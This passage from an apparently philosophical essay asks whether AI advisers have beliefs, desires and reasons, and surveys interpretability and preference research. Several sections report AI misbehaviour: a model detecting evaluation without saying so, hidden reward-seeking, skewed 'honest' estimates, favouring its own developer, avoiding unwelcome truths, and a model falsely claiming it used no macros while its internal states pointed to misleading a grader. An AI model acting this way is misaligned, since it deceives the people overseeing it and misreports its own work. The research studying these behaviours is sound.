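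The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement, the truth direction they found was almost unrelated to the one for the statement alone. Yet the question also made some probes transfer better. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts when the model only processed the statements, but scored 0.96 when the prompts asked for an assessment. This sensitivity to wording need not count against belief, because a person can also read a sentence without judging whether it is true. Chalmers distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a network would hold in its weights, from the active judgements it makes in its activations. The study did not examine the models' answers, so it provides evidence about accuracy, coherence and uniformity but not about use.

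Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used probes to test how well models internally separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements to look less like familiar text, and concluded that the separation relies on superficial resemblance to such text. Negation was an exception. It did not change the probes' performance, but it made the model's own "true" and "false" answers worse at separating the statements.

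*Represented but misread* (2026) found a wider gap between what probes decoded and what models answered in two base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Probes decoded the truth of every negated statement correctly. The study measured the models' answers by d′, which is 0 if the answers do not distinguish true from false and negative if they tend to reverse them. The OLMo 2 base model scored only 0.80, and the Apertus base model scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers, both models also answered correctly, and the probes remained perfect.

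This is good evidence that a model can have information about truth without using it. The base models had this information for negated statements but largely failed to use it until they were fine-tuned. However, in both base models, a probe trained on simple statements mistook true negated statements for false ones and false for true. These models therefore had more than one internal signal that could be taken for a belief. Their answers may have followed the signal unaffected by "not", although the researchers did not check this statement by statement.

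### Reading internal activity as text

A probe tests only for the distinction its makers trained it on, and they must already know which training statements are true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid these limits by training two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation from the original model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

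Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers examined it with a method that describes a model's internal states in words. They found cases where the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. They corroborated these findings with independent methods, because the method's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. For the model to have believed this, the information would have to be present and also affect what the model did, for example by making it more cautious than it is outside tests.

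Other tools help show whether models draw inferences. In an early experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called". Chalmers takes such failures to show that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research digest, it revealed a small set of concepts on which multi-step reasoning causally depends. For instance, to name the antidote to the blood thinner that the antibiotic co-trimoxazole strengthens, a model has to get from co-trimoxazole to warfarin and then to vitamin K, perhaps without ever writing "warfarin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026),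 in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that finds such intermediate steps more reliably.

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs may miss problems. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced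 a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. Researchers are still far from producing a complete log of a model's "thoughts", but they can look for particular states and test what those states do.

### What else the internal states might be

A state that separates true from false statements might instead track what people generally say. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a state that represents "true and believed by most Westerners". Testing the state's accuracy cannot rule this out, because researchers have to test on settled facts, which most informed people accept. Testing its coherence can't either, because popular opinion on such facts is also fairly consistent.

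Better evidence comes from facts about which the public has no opinion. In a 2024 study that Chalmers describes, Jiahai Feng and colleagues gave a model short texts about people and decoded propositions from its activations, such as that Greg lives in Italy. The public has no opinion about Greg that could explain this result. But the state might still represent only the content of the text. To test this, a researcher could give version C a chart that lists warfarin, followed by a pharmacy note that the patient stopped taking it last month. A belief that the patient takes warfarin should change when the model reads the note, whereas a record of the chart's contents would not.

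A second sceptical reading is that a language model represents only what text is likely to come next. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but we have many true beliefs. Chalmers adds that developers usually train models further by rewarding true answers.

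Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way predicting text could produce a representation of truth. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true statements from false ones. This improved its predictions, because whether one statement is true is a clue to whether the next one will be. The researchers also found signs of the same pattern in full-sized models.

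The result removes the main reason for thinking that a text predictor could not represent truth. It doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because true statements in data like this tend to appear in reliable writing, so a model could do equally well by representing whether the source is careful. Researchers could test this by placing true statements about drugs in a text full of errors and checking whether the model's internal state tracks the truth of the statements or the reliability of the text. Even then, a change in the state would be hard to interpret, since a sensible reader also trusts a statement less when everything around it is wrong.

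The third reading compares a chat assistant to an actor. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of such systems as playing characters. On this view, version C's warning about bleeding shows what a careful medical assistant would say, just as an actor's lines show what Hamlet would say. But an actor also has beliefs of his own, such as where the edge of the stage is, so role play alone does not rule out beliefs in the system. The sceptic must also claim that the model has no views apart from its characters' views.

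Experiments could test whether a model has beliefs apart from those of the characters it plays. Researchers could have a model play an honest pharmacist, a quack and a liar, ask each about the same drug, and probe the activations to see whether the model represents a claim about the drug as true. If that representation changed with every character, the model would have no view apart from the character's. If it stayed the same, researchers could reverse it and check whether the honest pharmacist began to give false answers and the liar true ones. That result would be strong evidence for belief, because a single internal state would be guiding different characters' answers in ways that suit each character.

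An experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku partly supports the comparison with an actor. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the fall to internal signals of harm and refusal that made the model attend less to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal signal raised accuracy to 93 percent. Since this change did not teach the model any facts, the wrong answers don't seem to reflect a different view of the facts. But the experiment does not show that the model kept the same verdict about each question throughout, as the comparison would require.

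### Two answers about one drug

One doctor might ask version C, "Is it safe to add co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin?" and get a warning. Another might ask, "There's no reason not to add co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin, is there?" and be told it is safe. Both questions are about the same combination of drugs, so at least one answer is wrong. Whether version C has a false belief, two beliefs or none depends on what caused it to give those answers.

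Version C could have one true belief. An internal state would then mark the combination as dangerous under both wordings, and altering that state would change the warning, but the phrase "no reason not to" in the second question would keep the state from affecting the answer. The base models that mishandled negated statements had a similar gap between internal state and answer. Version C would be like a doctor who knows the risk but says "yes" to a confusing question when she means "no". However, if the state did not guide the answer under most wordings, it would fail the criterion of use, and there would be little reason to call it version C's belief.

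A false belief is the least likely explanation. Chalmers treats a stable wrong answer as a sign of a false belief, and here the answer changes with the wording. The system could still have a false belief if its internal state marks the combination as safe under both wordings and its warning is correct only by luck, because a general habit of caution produces a warning whenever someone asks directly whether a drug is safe.

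The internal state might also change with the answer. Some would say that version C then has two beliefs, just as a person can hold conflicting beliefs because she never considers them together. Each belief would then have to shape related advice on the prompts where it appears. After calling the combination safe, version C should also say that no extra clotting tests are needed and should leave the warfarin dose alone. If "safe" appears in one reply and has no effect on any other advice, it is a response to the wording and not a second belief. Chalmers suggests that when the verdict depends on the prompt, the system makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the corresponding human condition "in-between believing".

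How often the answer changes also matters. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes theories on which a system's beliefs depend on how it is disposed to act, and notes that irrelevant features of a prompt may change a language model's behaviour. Under such a theory, if version C warns against the combination in 97 of 100 rewordings, it can count as believing that the combination is dangerous and sometimes making a mistake. If it warns in about half of them, it has no belief either way, even if all its answers sound equally confident.

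People are inconsistent too. A doctor may correctly answer in an examination that co-trimoxazole interacts with warfarin, then prescribe both on a busy night. We say that she forgot for a moment, not that she lacked the belief, and we expect that if someone shows her the prescription she will see the mistake, cancel the order and be more careful next time. Version C may also withdraw its answer when a doctor points out the contradiction, and may then give consistent advice for the rest of the conversation. But conversations do not normally change a model's weights. Unless the program around the model stores the correction, it is lost when the conversation ends, and the next doctor who asks whether there is "no reason not to" add the drug may again hear that it is safe.

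## Whether current AI systems have desires or goals of their own

Suppose version C does believe that co-trimoxazole is dangerous with warfarin. On Davidson's theory, this belief alone doesn't give it a reason to warn the doctor, since a poisoner could have the same belief and recommend the drug because of it. Version C also needs a pro attitude, a state of its own that favours preventing bleeds, giving correct answers or something else that a warning would achieve.

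Desires may be harder to establish in an AI adviser than beliefs. Researchers can test a candidate belief against the facts, but no facts make a desire correct, so they have no correct answers for training a probe to detect desires. Advisers also get few chances to show what they want. A doctor who wants her patient to recover will ring the laboratory unprompted and try something else if nobody answers, whereas version C usually replies to a question and stops. The doctor who asked version C for advice wants to avoid a bleed, and her desire and what version C has learned about drugs may be enough to predict its warning, without attributing a desire to version C.

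### Four things people call a goal

People who say that an AI system has a goal may mean any of four things.

- Training objective: the quantity that training pushed up or down. For version B, the dosing model, this was the gap between its doses and those that had worked for past patients. For version C it was success at predicting the next word, and later the scores that developers gave its answers.
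- Instruction: what the prompt tells the system to do, such as "Recommend the safest antibiotic for this patient".
- Represented goal: a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and directs processing towards it.
- Revealed preference: a stable tendency to choose one option over another.

Training objectives and instructions describe what people did to the system or asked of it. A pro attitude has to be the system's own, so only a represented goal or a revealed preference could count as one. Realists will add that a revealed preference counts only if some internal state explains it.

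A system's choices can also depart from its instructions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times and answered 36 million. The summary of its reasoning kept describing the estimates as honest. The model was instructed only to be accurate, so something else must have favoured the lower number.

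### Language agents with stored goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing systems have desires. Their examples are language agents, which place a language model inside a larger program that gives it memory, goals and plans. The best known are the agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023.

1. It starts with a text describing its occupation, relationships and goals.
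2. The program adds whatever the agent observes to a memory file.
3. The language model rates the memories for importance and draws general conclusions from them, a step called reflection.
4. Each day the model writes a plan based on the memories and goals, and the agent follows the plan or revises it as things happen.

One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

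Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has desires on most leading theories. Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent had that disposition towards the party. For interpretivists, a desire for the party explains many conversations that otherwise have little in common. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a realist, held that desires must be states that have content and causal powers and largely obey the common-sense rules of belief and desire. The sentences in the memory file seem to meet these conditions. The main exceptions are theories that define desire by the workings of the human mind in particular and, if the agents aren't conscious, theories on which desiring involves a disposition to feel pleasure.

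The stored goal shapes the whole system's plans over several days, as a desire would. One can fairly object that the goal is just an instruction that the program keeps pasting into the prompt. This objection would be strong if the language model were the agent, but the claim is about the whole system. A realist may still ask, as with the planning program's records, whether the stored sentence means anything to the system.

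Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also rule out systems that work like a marionette. A marionette could move just like someone with beliefs and desires, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. Version A, the fixed list of drug pairs, comes close to this because pharmacists decided which warning each pair should produce. Version C does not, because nobody had its recommendation for this patient in mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident about language models on their own, which may lack desires stable enough for agency. Version C therefore has a better claim to agency if its program stores a goal such as "prevent bleeding" throughout the treatment.

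### When a goal counts as a desire

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. Supervised learning gives a system the right output for each input, while reinforcement learning lets it learn to exploit the effects of its outputs on what it encounters next. On this view, Version B would not be an agent, because it learned to match doses to records and its doses never changed which record came next. Version C may be one, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train assistants. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead have a form of agency that we may reasonably call action for reasons.

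Butlin has also replied to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, he accepts that the Smallville agents are agents but doubts that they have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man whose mental state makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off, although he sees nothing good in it. Like a stored goal, this state combines with his beliefs to cause action, but it hardly seems to be a desire.

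Butlin therefore adds two requirements. The process that selects actions must have the function of serving the system's goals. It is an open question whether a model trained to predict text has acquired that function. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as people do when frustration leads them to give up one aim for another. The Smallville agents fail the second requirement because their designers fixed their goals, and the agents reflect on their memories but not on their goals.

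Both sides mainly ask whether things can go well or badly for these systems, and that may require more than acting for a reason does. For Davidson, someone who acts on a sudden urge acts for a reason even if the urge fits nothing else she wants. So Butlin's demand for a history of revision is probably too strict for Davidson's purposes. But the radio man is still a problem for Davidson, because a primary reason has to show what the agent saw in the action, and the radio man saw nothing in it.

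### Fitting preferences to a single scale

Other researchers look for preferences in the choices that models make. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They then tested whether a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, could reproduce the answers. Their method treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and predicts choices by the formula

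P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so equal means give a probability of 0.5.

Suppose version C compares each pair of three outcomes 100 times. For simplicity, assume every variance is 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. Version C picks "the patient avoids a bleed" over "the infection clears a day sooner" 84 times. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the two means are 1 apart. It picks the quicker recovery over "the doctor thanks the assistant" 69 times, which puts those means 0.5 apart. If the thanks has a utility of 0, the quicker recovery has 0.5 and avoiding a bleed has 1.5.

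These numbers predict a comparison that we haven't used yet. Version C should choose avoiding a bleed over the thanks about 93 times, because Φ(1.5) is about 0.93. A result near 93 would suggest that a single scale can account for all three sets of choices. If version C chose the thanks 60 times instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no three numbers could reproduce them.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles became rarer as models grew, with their probability falling below 1 percent in the largest. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

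However, the answers in the main experiment were just the letters A and B, and nothing depended on them. The researchers also asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the results. A model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between all outcomes, so a good fit to the pooled answers doesn't show that order had no effect on individual answers.

### Choices that change with the wording

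*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on two logically equivalent versions of the same choice. The models picked option B in 4.3 percent of 1,640 responses to one version and 68.8 percent of 1,640 responses to the other. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that in one experiment, responses were generally not consistent when the set-up changed.

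*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) suggests one reason why such results are hard to interpret. In a classic experiment, people tend to take a sure option when the problem describes the outcomes as gains, and to gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. When the prompt didn't name this experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option under both descriptions. When the prompt named it, the model took the sure option 99.4 percent of the time for gains and 37.5 percent for losses. The gap was even larger on newly invented scenarios, so the model wasn't simply recalling a textbook figure. It may have been producing the result the experiment is known for, in which case its choices are poor evidence of what it prefers.

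People's choices, like those of AI systems, can change with the wording of a question, and we don't conclude that people want nothing. A passing preference can count as a pro attitude for as long as it lasts. But if an AI system recommends an operation that 90 percent of patients survive and advises against one that kills 10 percent, how much it favours the patient's survival can't explain both answers, because the survival rate is the same.

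*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are consistent when they judge what someone else wants, as advisers often have to do. Six models gave numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for a flight or hotel, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. These judgements were about a person's preferences, so they don't show that the models lacked preferences of their own. But they do mean that version C could want to serve a patient's wishes and still have no consistent picture of them.

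### Preferences in work and advice

A system that wants an outcome should tend to do more to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models and four writing tasks. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices, and these correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back from the fit. They then told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

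The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the text about consequences did affect them. They seem to rank outcomes when asked, but not to work harder for the ones they rank highly. However, an adviser that wanted only to do each task well would show the same pattern, because it would work equally hard whatever the sponsor funded.

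In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 percent of the time. All 20 also tended to avoid requests for product or service recommendations, which counts somewhat against the idea that AI advisers want to advise. But the order of the questions still mattered a great deal, and six of the 20 models had a strong bias towards either the first or the second.

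Some preferences affect advice. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, mentioning that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This contrasts with Zhou and Ackerman's result, and may mean that some preferences influence work while most fitted rankings do not.

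*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing Davidson's pair. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then calculated which penalties for errors and deferrals would make the decisions sensible, given the probabilities. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 30 percent, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it. Both are higher than 0.5, so a system with these penalties should defer.

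The fitted costs matched 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the costs the models gave when prompted matched only 24 to 60 percent. This mismatch alone needn't count against a pro attitude, since people also misreport their reasons. A more serious problem appeared when the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt. The decisions became more consistent, but the fitted costs also changed, as if deferring had become a worse outcome. Davidson's theory treats beliefs and wants as separate states, so we would not expect a doctor to care less about missed illnesses after being reminded of her own estimate.

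### A preference inside the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, including Butlin, looked for preferences inside a model by training a probe to predict from its activations how strongly it preferred each of thousands of tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, they then added the probe's learned direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from the activations for another. The model chose the first task between about 1 percent and 99 percent of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change.

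The direction seems to track how the model evaluates a task rather than what the task is about. Harmful tasks normally scored 4.52 points lower on it than harmless ones, but they scored 1.15 points higher when a prompt gave the model an evil character. The direction is the best candidate so far for a pro attitude inside a language model, because it scores some options above others and changing it changes what the model chooses. However, in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, researchers could use such a direction to predict choices but not to control them.

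It is also unclear whose preferences these are, because the researchers found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same across all the characters. That makes it hard to say what the model wants in general, but Davidson's theory concerns only what caused this particular output. A preference that version C has only while it plays a medical assistant could therefore still be its reason for the advice.

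### Aims that undermine one another

Suppose a language agent's file contains two goals, "discharge the patient today" and "use the most effective antibiotic", and that antibiotic is an injection that patients receive only in hospital. Each sentence could meet Fodor's conditions. If the agent didn't weigh one goal against the other, it might arrange the discharge for the morning and order the injections for the afternoon.

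Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argued in April 2026 that realists should take this problem more seriously. The argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who attributes goals on the basis of behaviour must find some coherence in it, since otherwise there would be no pattern to explain.
2. Realists identify each goal by the internal state that represents it, so nothing in their view rules out a system whose goals constantly defeat one another.
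3. Agents characteristically have ways of preventing this, such as weighing their goals against one another in a fairly stable way.
4. So realist accounts of agency should include mechanisms for coherence among their conditions.

Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants food but also her friends' respect, and so takes less than she would like. Coherence comes in degrees, and people often fall short of it. Shea thinks the need for coherence grows as a system gets better at pursuing goals, because the system then has more ways to defeat its own aims.

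The compatibility filter in the 1988 planning design is a mechanism of this kind, since it removes options that conflict with the existing plan. Version C may have nothing similar outside its language model. Training could produce such a mechanism inside the model, as Shea allows, but a low rate of preference cycles is only indirect evidence for one. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that we shouldn't treat agents built on language models as normal agents that sustain coherent goals, because they inherit the underlying models' unpredictability.

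For a single recommendation, it may be enough that one preference prevails at the time. Shea's requirement matters more when version C advises on weeks of treatment and has to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of infection in much the same way throughout.

### Whether borrowed goals count

Someone might accept all this evidence and still argue that any goal version C serves belongs to its developers, who decided what to reward, or to the doctor, who wrote the instruction.

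But people also get their goals from outside themselves. If a goal had to originate with a person to be their own, people would have very few. We evolved to feel thirst and to like sugar, and parents teach children to care about honesty long before the children can judge whether they should. A pharmacist may check for drug interactions because the hospital told her to, and she still wants to find them.

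The objector therefore needs another difference, perhaps that the pharmacist can weigh the hospital's aim against her other aims and refuse a dangerous order. This is similar to Butlin's requirement about how desires develop and O'Brien's requirement of some independence from the designer's wishes. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, suggests instead that complex desires must be built out of simpler ones, and that the Go program AlphaGo and perhaps language models don't "really care" about anything. Some philosophers go further and hold that real goals require a body that has to maintain itself.

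These proposals concern how a goal works in the system now or how it developed there, and knowing that the goal came from outside doesn't settle either question. A goal that exists only in the doctor's prompt is hers, but if version C's processing represents the goal and uses it to choose between options she never considered, the goal could also be version C's.

Some of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found don't seem to have been assigned by anyone. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoided it. They also preferred questions inviting abstract reflection to the practical questions that people had asked. The researchers didn't compare the models with versions trained only to predict text, so these preferences may come from human writing, even if nobody assigned them. Such preferences aren't always good in an adviser. A tendency to avoid unwelcome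 truths is worse for the patient than an instruction to be candid, even though the tendency may be more version C's own.

### Wanting to answer well

Version C may not need to care about the patient. Suppose it has a pro attitude towards answering questions well, and believes that recommending a different antibiotic would answer this question well. This attitude and belief fit the recommendation in the way Davidson requires. Similarly, a pharmacist who dislikes a patient can give careful advice out of professional pride, and giving that advice is still her action.

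The attitude does limit which descriptions of the recommendation are intentional. If version C wanted only to answer well, it could intentionally answer the doctor's question, and could intentionally name a drug that avoids a bleed because a good answer would do so, but it would not be acting for the sake of the patient's safety. It would therefore have no reason to refuse if the doctor asked how to cause a bleed without detection.

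This attitude may also differ from the training objective. Training rewarded version C for good answers, but it may have acquired an attitude in favour of answers that people like, if it acquired one at all. Wang and colleagues found signs of both. The models preferred questions on which they could be very helpful, but had a stronger tendency to avoid questions with unwelcome answers. To separate the two in version C, a researcher could have the doctor say that she would much rather prescribe co-trimoxazole. If version C still recommended the safer drug across many such cases, that would be evidence that it favours correct answers. If its advice followed her wishes, it would more likely favour approval. Either attitude could complete Davidson's pair, because a pro attitude doesn't have to be a good one.

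## Whether such states and plans cause the advice in the right way

Suppose version C recommends a once-daily tablet for the patient on warfarin. The tablet is safer than co-trimoxazole, and the doctor has mentioned that she wants to prescribe it. If version C has one pro attitude towards giving safe advice and another towards pleasing the doctor, either attitude, paired with a matching belief, could explain the recommendation. On Davidson's theory, version C acted on whichever pair caused the recommendation. Researchers can look for the cause by changing one candidate at a time and checking whether the advice changes.

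### Changing one reason at a time

The simplest experiment is to change the prompt. A researcher writes four variants of the case, varying which drug is safer and which one the doctor would like, and runs each variant 100 times. The invented figures below show how often version C would recommend the tablet if only one of these two reasons affected its advice.

| Safer drug | Drug the doctor would like | If safety drives the advice | If the doctor's wish drives it |
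|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Tablet | 98 | 98 |
| Tablet | Co-trimoxazole | 95 | 6 |
| Co-trimoxazole | Tablet | 5 | 94 |
| Co-trimoxazole | Co-trimoxazole | 2 | 2 |

The original case is the first row, where the two explanations predict the same advice. Only the middle rows can separate them.

Even if the advice clearly followed the doctor's wishes, the system might be treating them as evidence in version C, since she has examined the patient and may know something that isn't in the chart. The researcher could test this by adding to the prompt that her preference is only a habit. Changing the prompt changes what the system reads, but Davidson's theory is about the states inside it, so researchers also edit a model's activations while leaving the prompt the same.

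Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They then took a written description of the model's activations at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted the difference between the two descriptions into an edit to the activations. This edit made odd answers much more common, and random edits had less effect.

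This is close to the experiment that Davidson's question calls for. The prompt stayed the same, one candidate belief changed, and the answer changed as we would expect from that belief. The experiment gives less support to the claim that a desire for reward also caused the answer, because the researchers didn't vary that desire separately. They also note that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

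### Choosing a word before writing the line

Advice usually takes many words, so a state that causes it may have to form early and guide what follows. The best-known evidence of such states in language models comes from a test of rhyming. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings.

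The researchers then changed the selection by inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time, and the earlier words in the line changed as well. For example, a line that had ended in "night" became one about a green meadow. The same edit had no effect at other points in the text. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

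Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting the description of its activations to replace rabbits with mice. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so the edit didn't always give the model a coherent new plan.

Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes it as universal, after finding that in many models an edit at the end of one line could change the next rhyme and the words leading up to it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. They found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when writing.

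Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Pushing a model's activations towards a word shows that a state of that kind can control the line, but it may also create a plan that the model wouldn't have formed by itself. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which the same representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier text that prepares for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases, such as when a plan to write "accountant" leads them to write "an" first. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead unless researchers steered them towards a word.

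Version C might similarly select a drug before it writes any explanation. If that selection shaped the sentences leading up to the drug's name, it would control the output and prompt suitable means. These are two of the roles Bratman gives to intentions, but the selection would play them only during one answer.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be genuine even when it comes after the choice. An experienced pharmacist may know the right drug at once and then write down why. Her account is accurate if the considerations in it are the ones that led her to choose the drug.

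A model's account of how it reached an answer can misdescribe what caused that answer, even when nothing is at stake. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But inside the model, one process estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied cases where a hint was the real cause of a model's answer. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint towards one answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking the correct choice, or an answer the researchers had placed in the model's own earlier turn. If the hint points to B, a model that would have answered B anyway is called "aligned", one that switches to B is "motivated", and one that keeps its original answer is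 "resistant".

The aligned and motivated models both answer B, and either may write a sensible argument for B. They differ in the answer to Davidson's question. The researchers excluded every run whose reasoning mentioned the hint and trained probes on the activations from the rest. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes identified motivated runs with a score between 65 and 82 percent, where 50 is guessing. These early probes distinguished motivated runs from aligned ones about as well as another language model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that reader, so the activations contained evidence about the cause that the reader didn't get from the text.

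In one model, the researchers also used a probe to track the hint, an expert's suggested answer, through the reasoning. The probe's accuracy in identifying that answer was 99 percent at the start, barely above chance in the middle, and 95 percent near the end. The hint seems to become active again as the model approaches its answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes detect cause the switch. The labels also don't always identify what caused an answer. An aligned model would have answered B without the hint, but the hint may still have produced B on this occasion, before any other reason could. Following an expert is also often sensible. If version C recommends the tablet because the doctor favours it and doctors are usually right, it has a good primary reason. Its fault is that it gives only the drug's safety as the reason.

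Another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is closer to medical advice. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do a sum using a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis confirmed that its own figure influenced the report more than the tool's did. If version C did the same with a dose calculator, a doctor who saw it call the calculator would be wrong to assume that the dose came from there, even if the dose were correct.

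The same method can suggest motives that a model never writes down. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. However, such descriptions can also include false details, such as references to earlier text that doesn't exist, and they are more reliable about general themes than particulars. A motive found this way is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by editing the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

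### Judging one thing and doing another

Research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives reason to distrust version C's answer if a doctor simply asks it whether it would ever recommend a drug just to please her.

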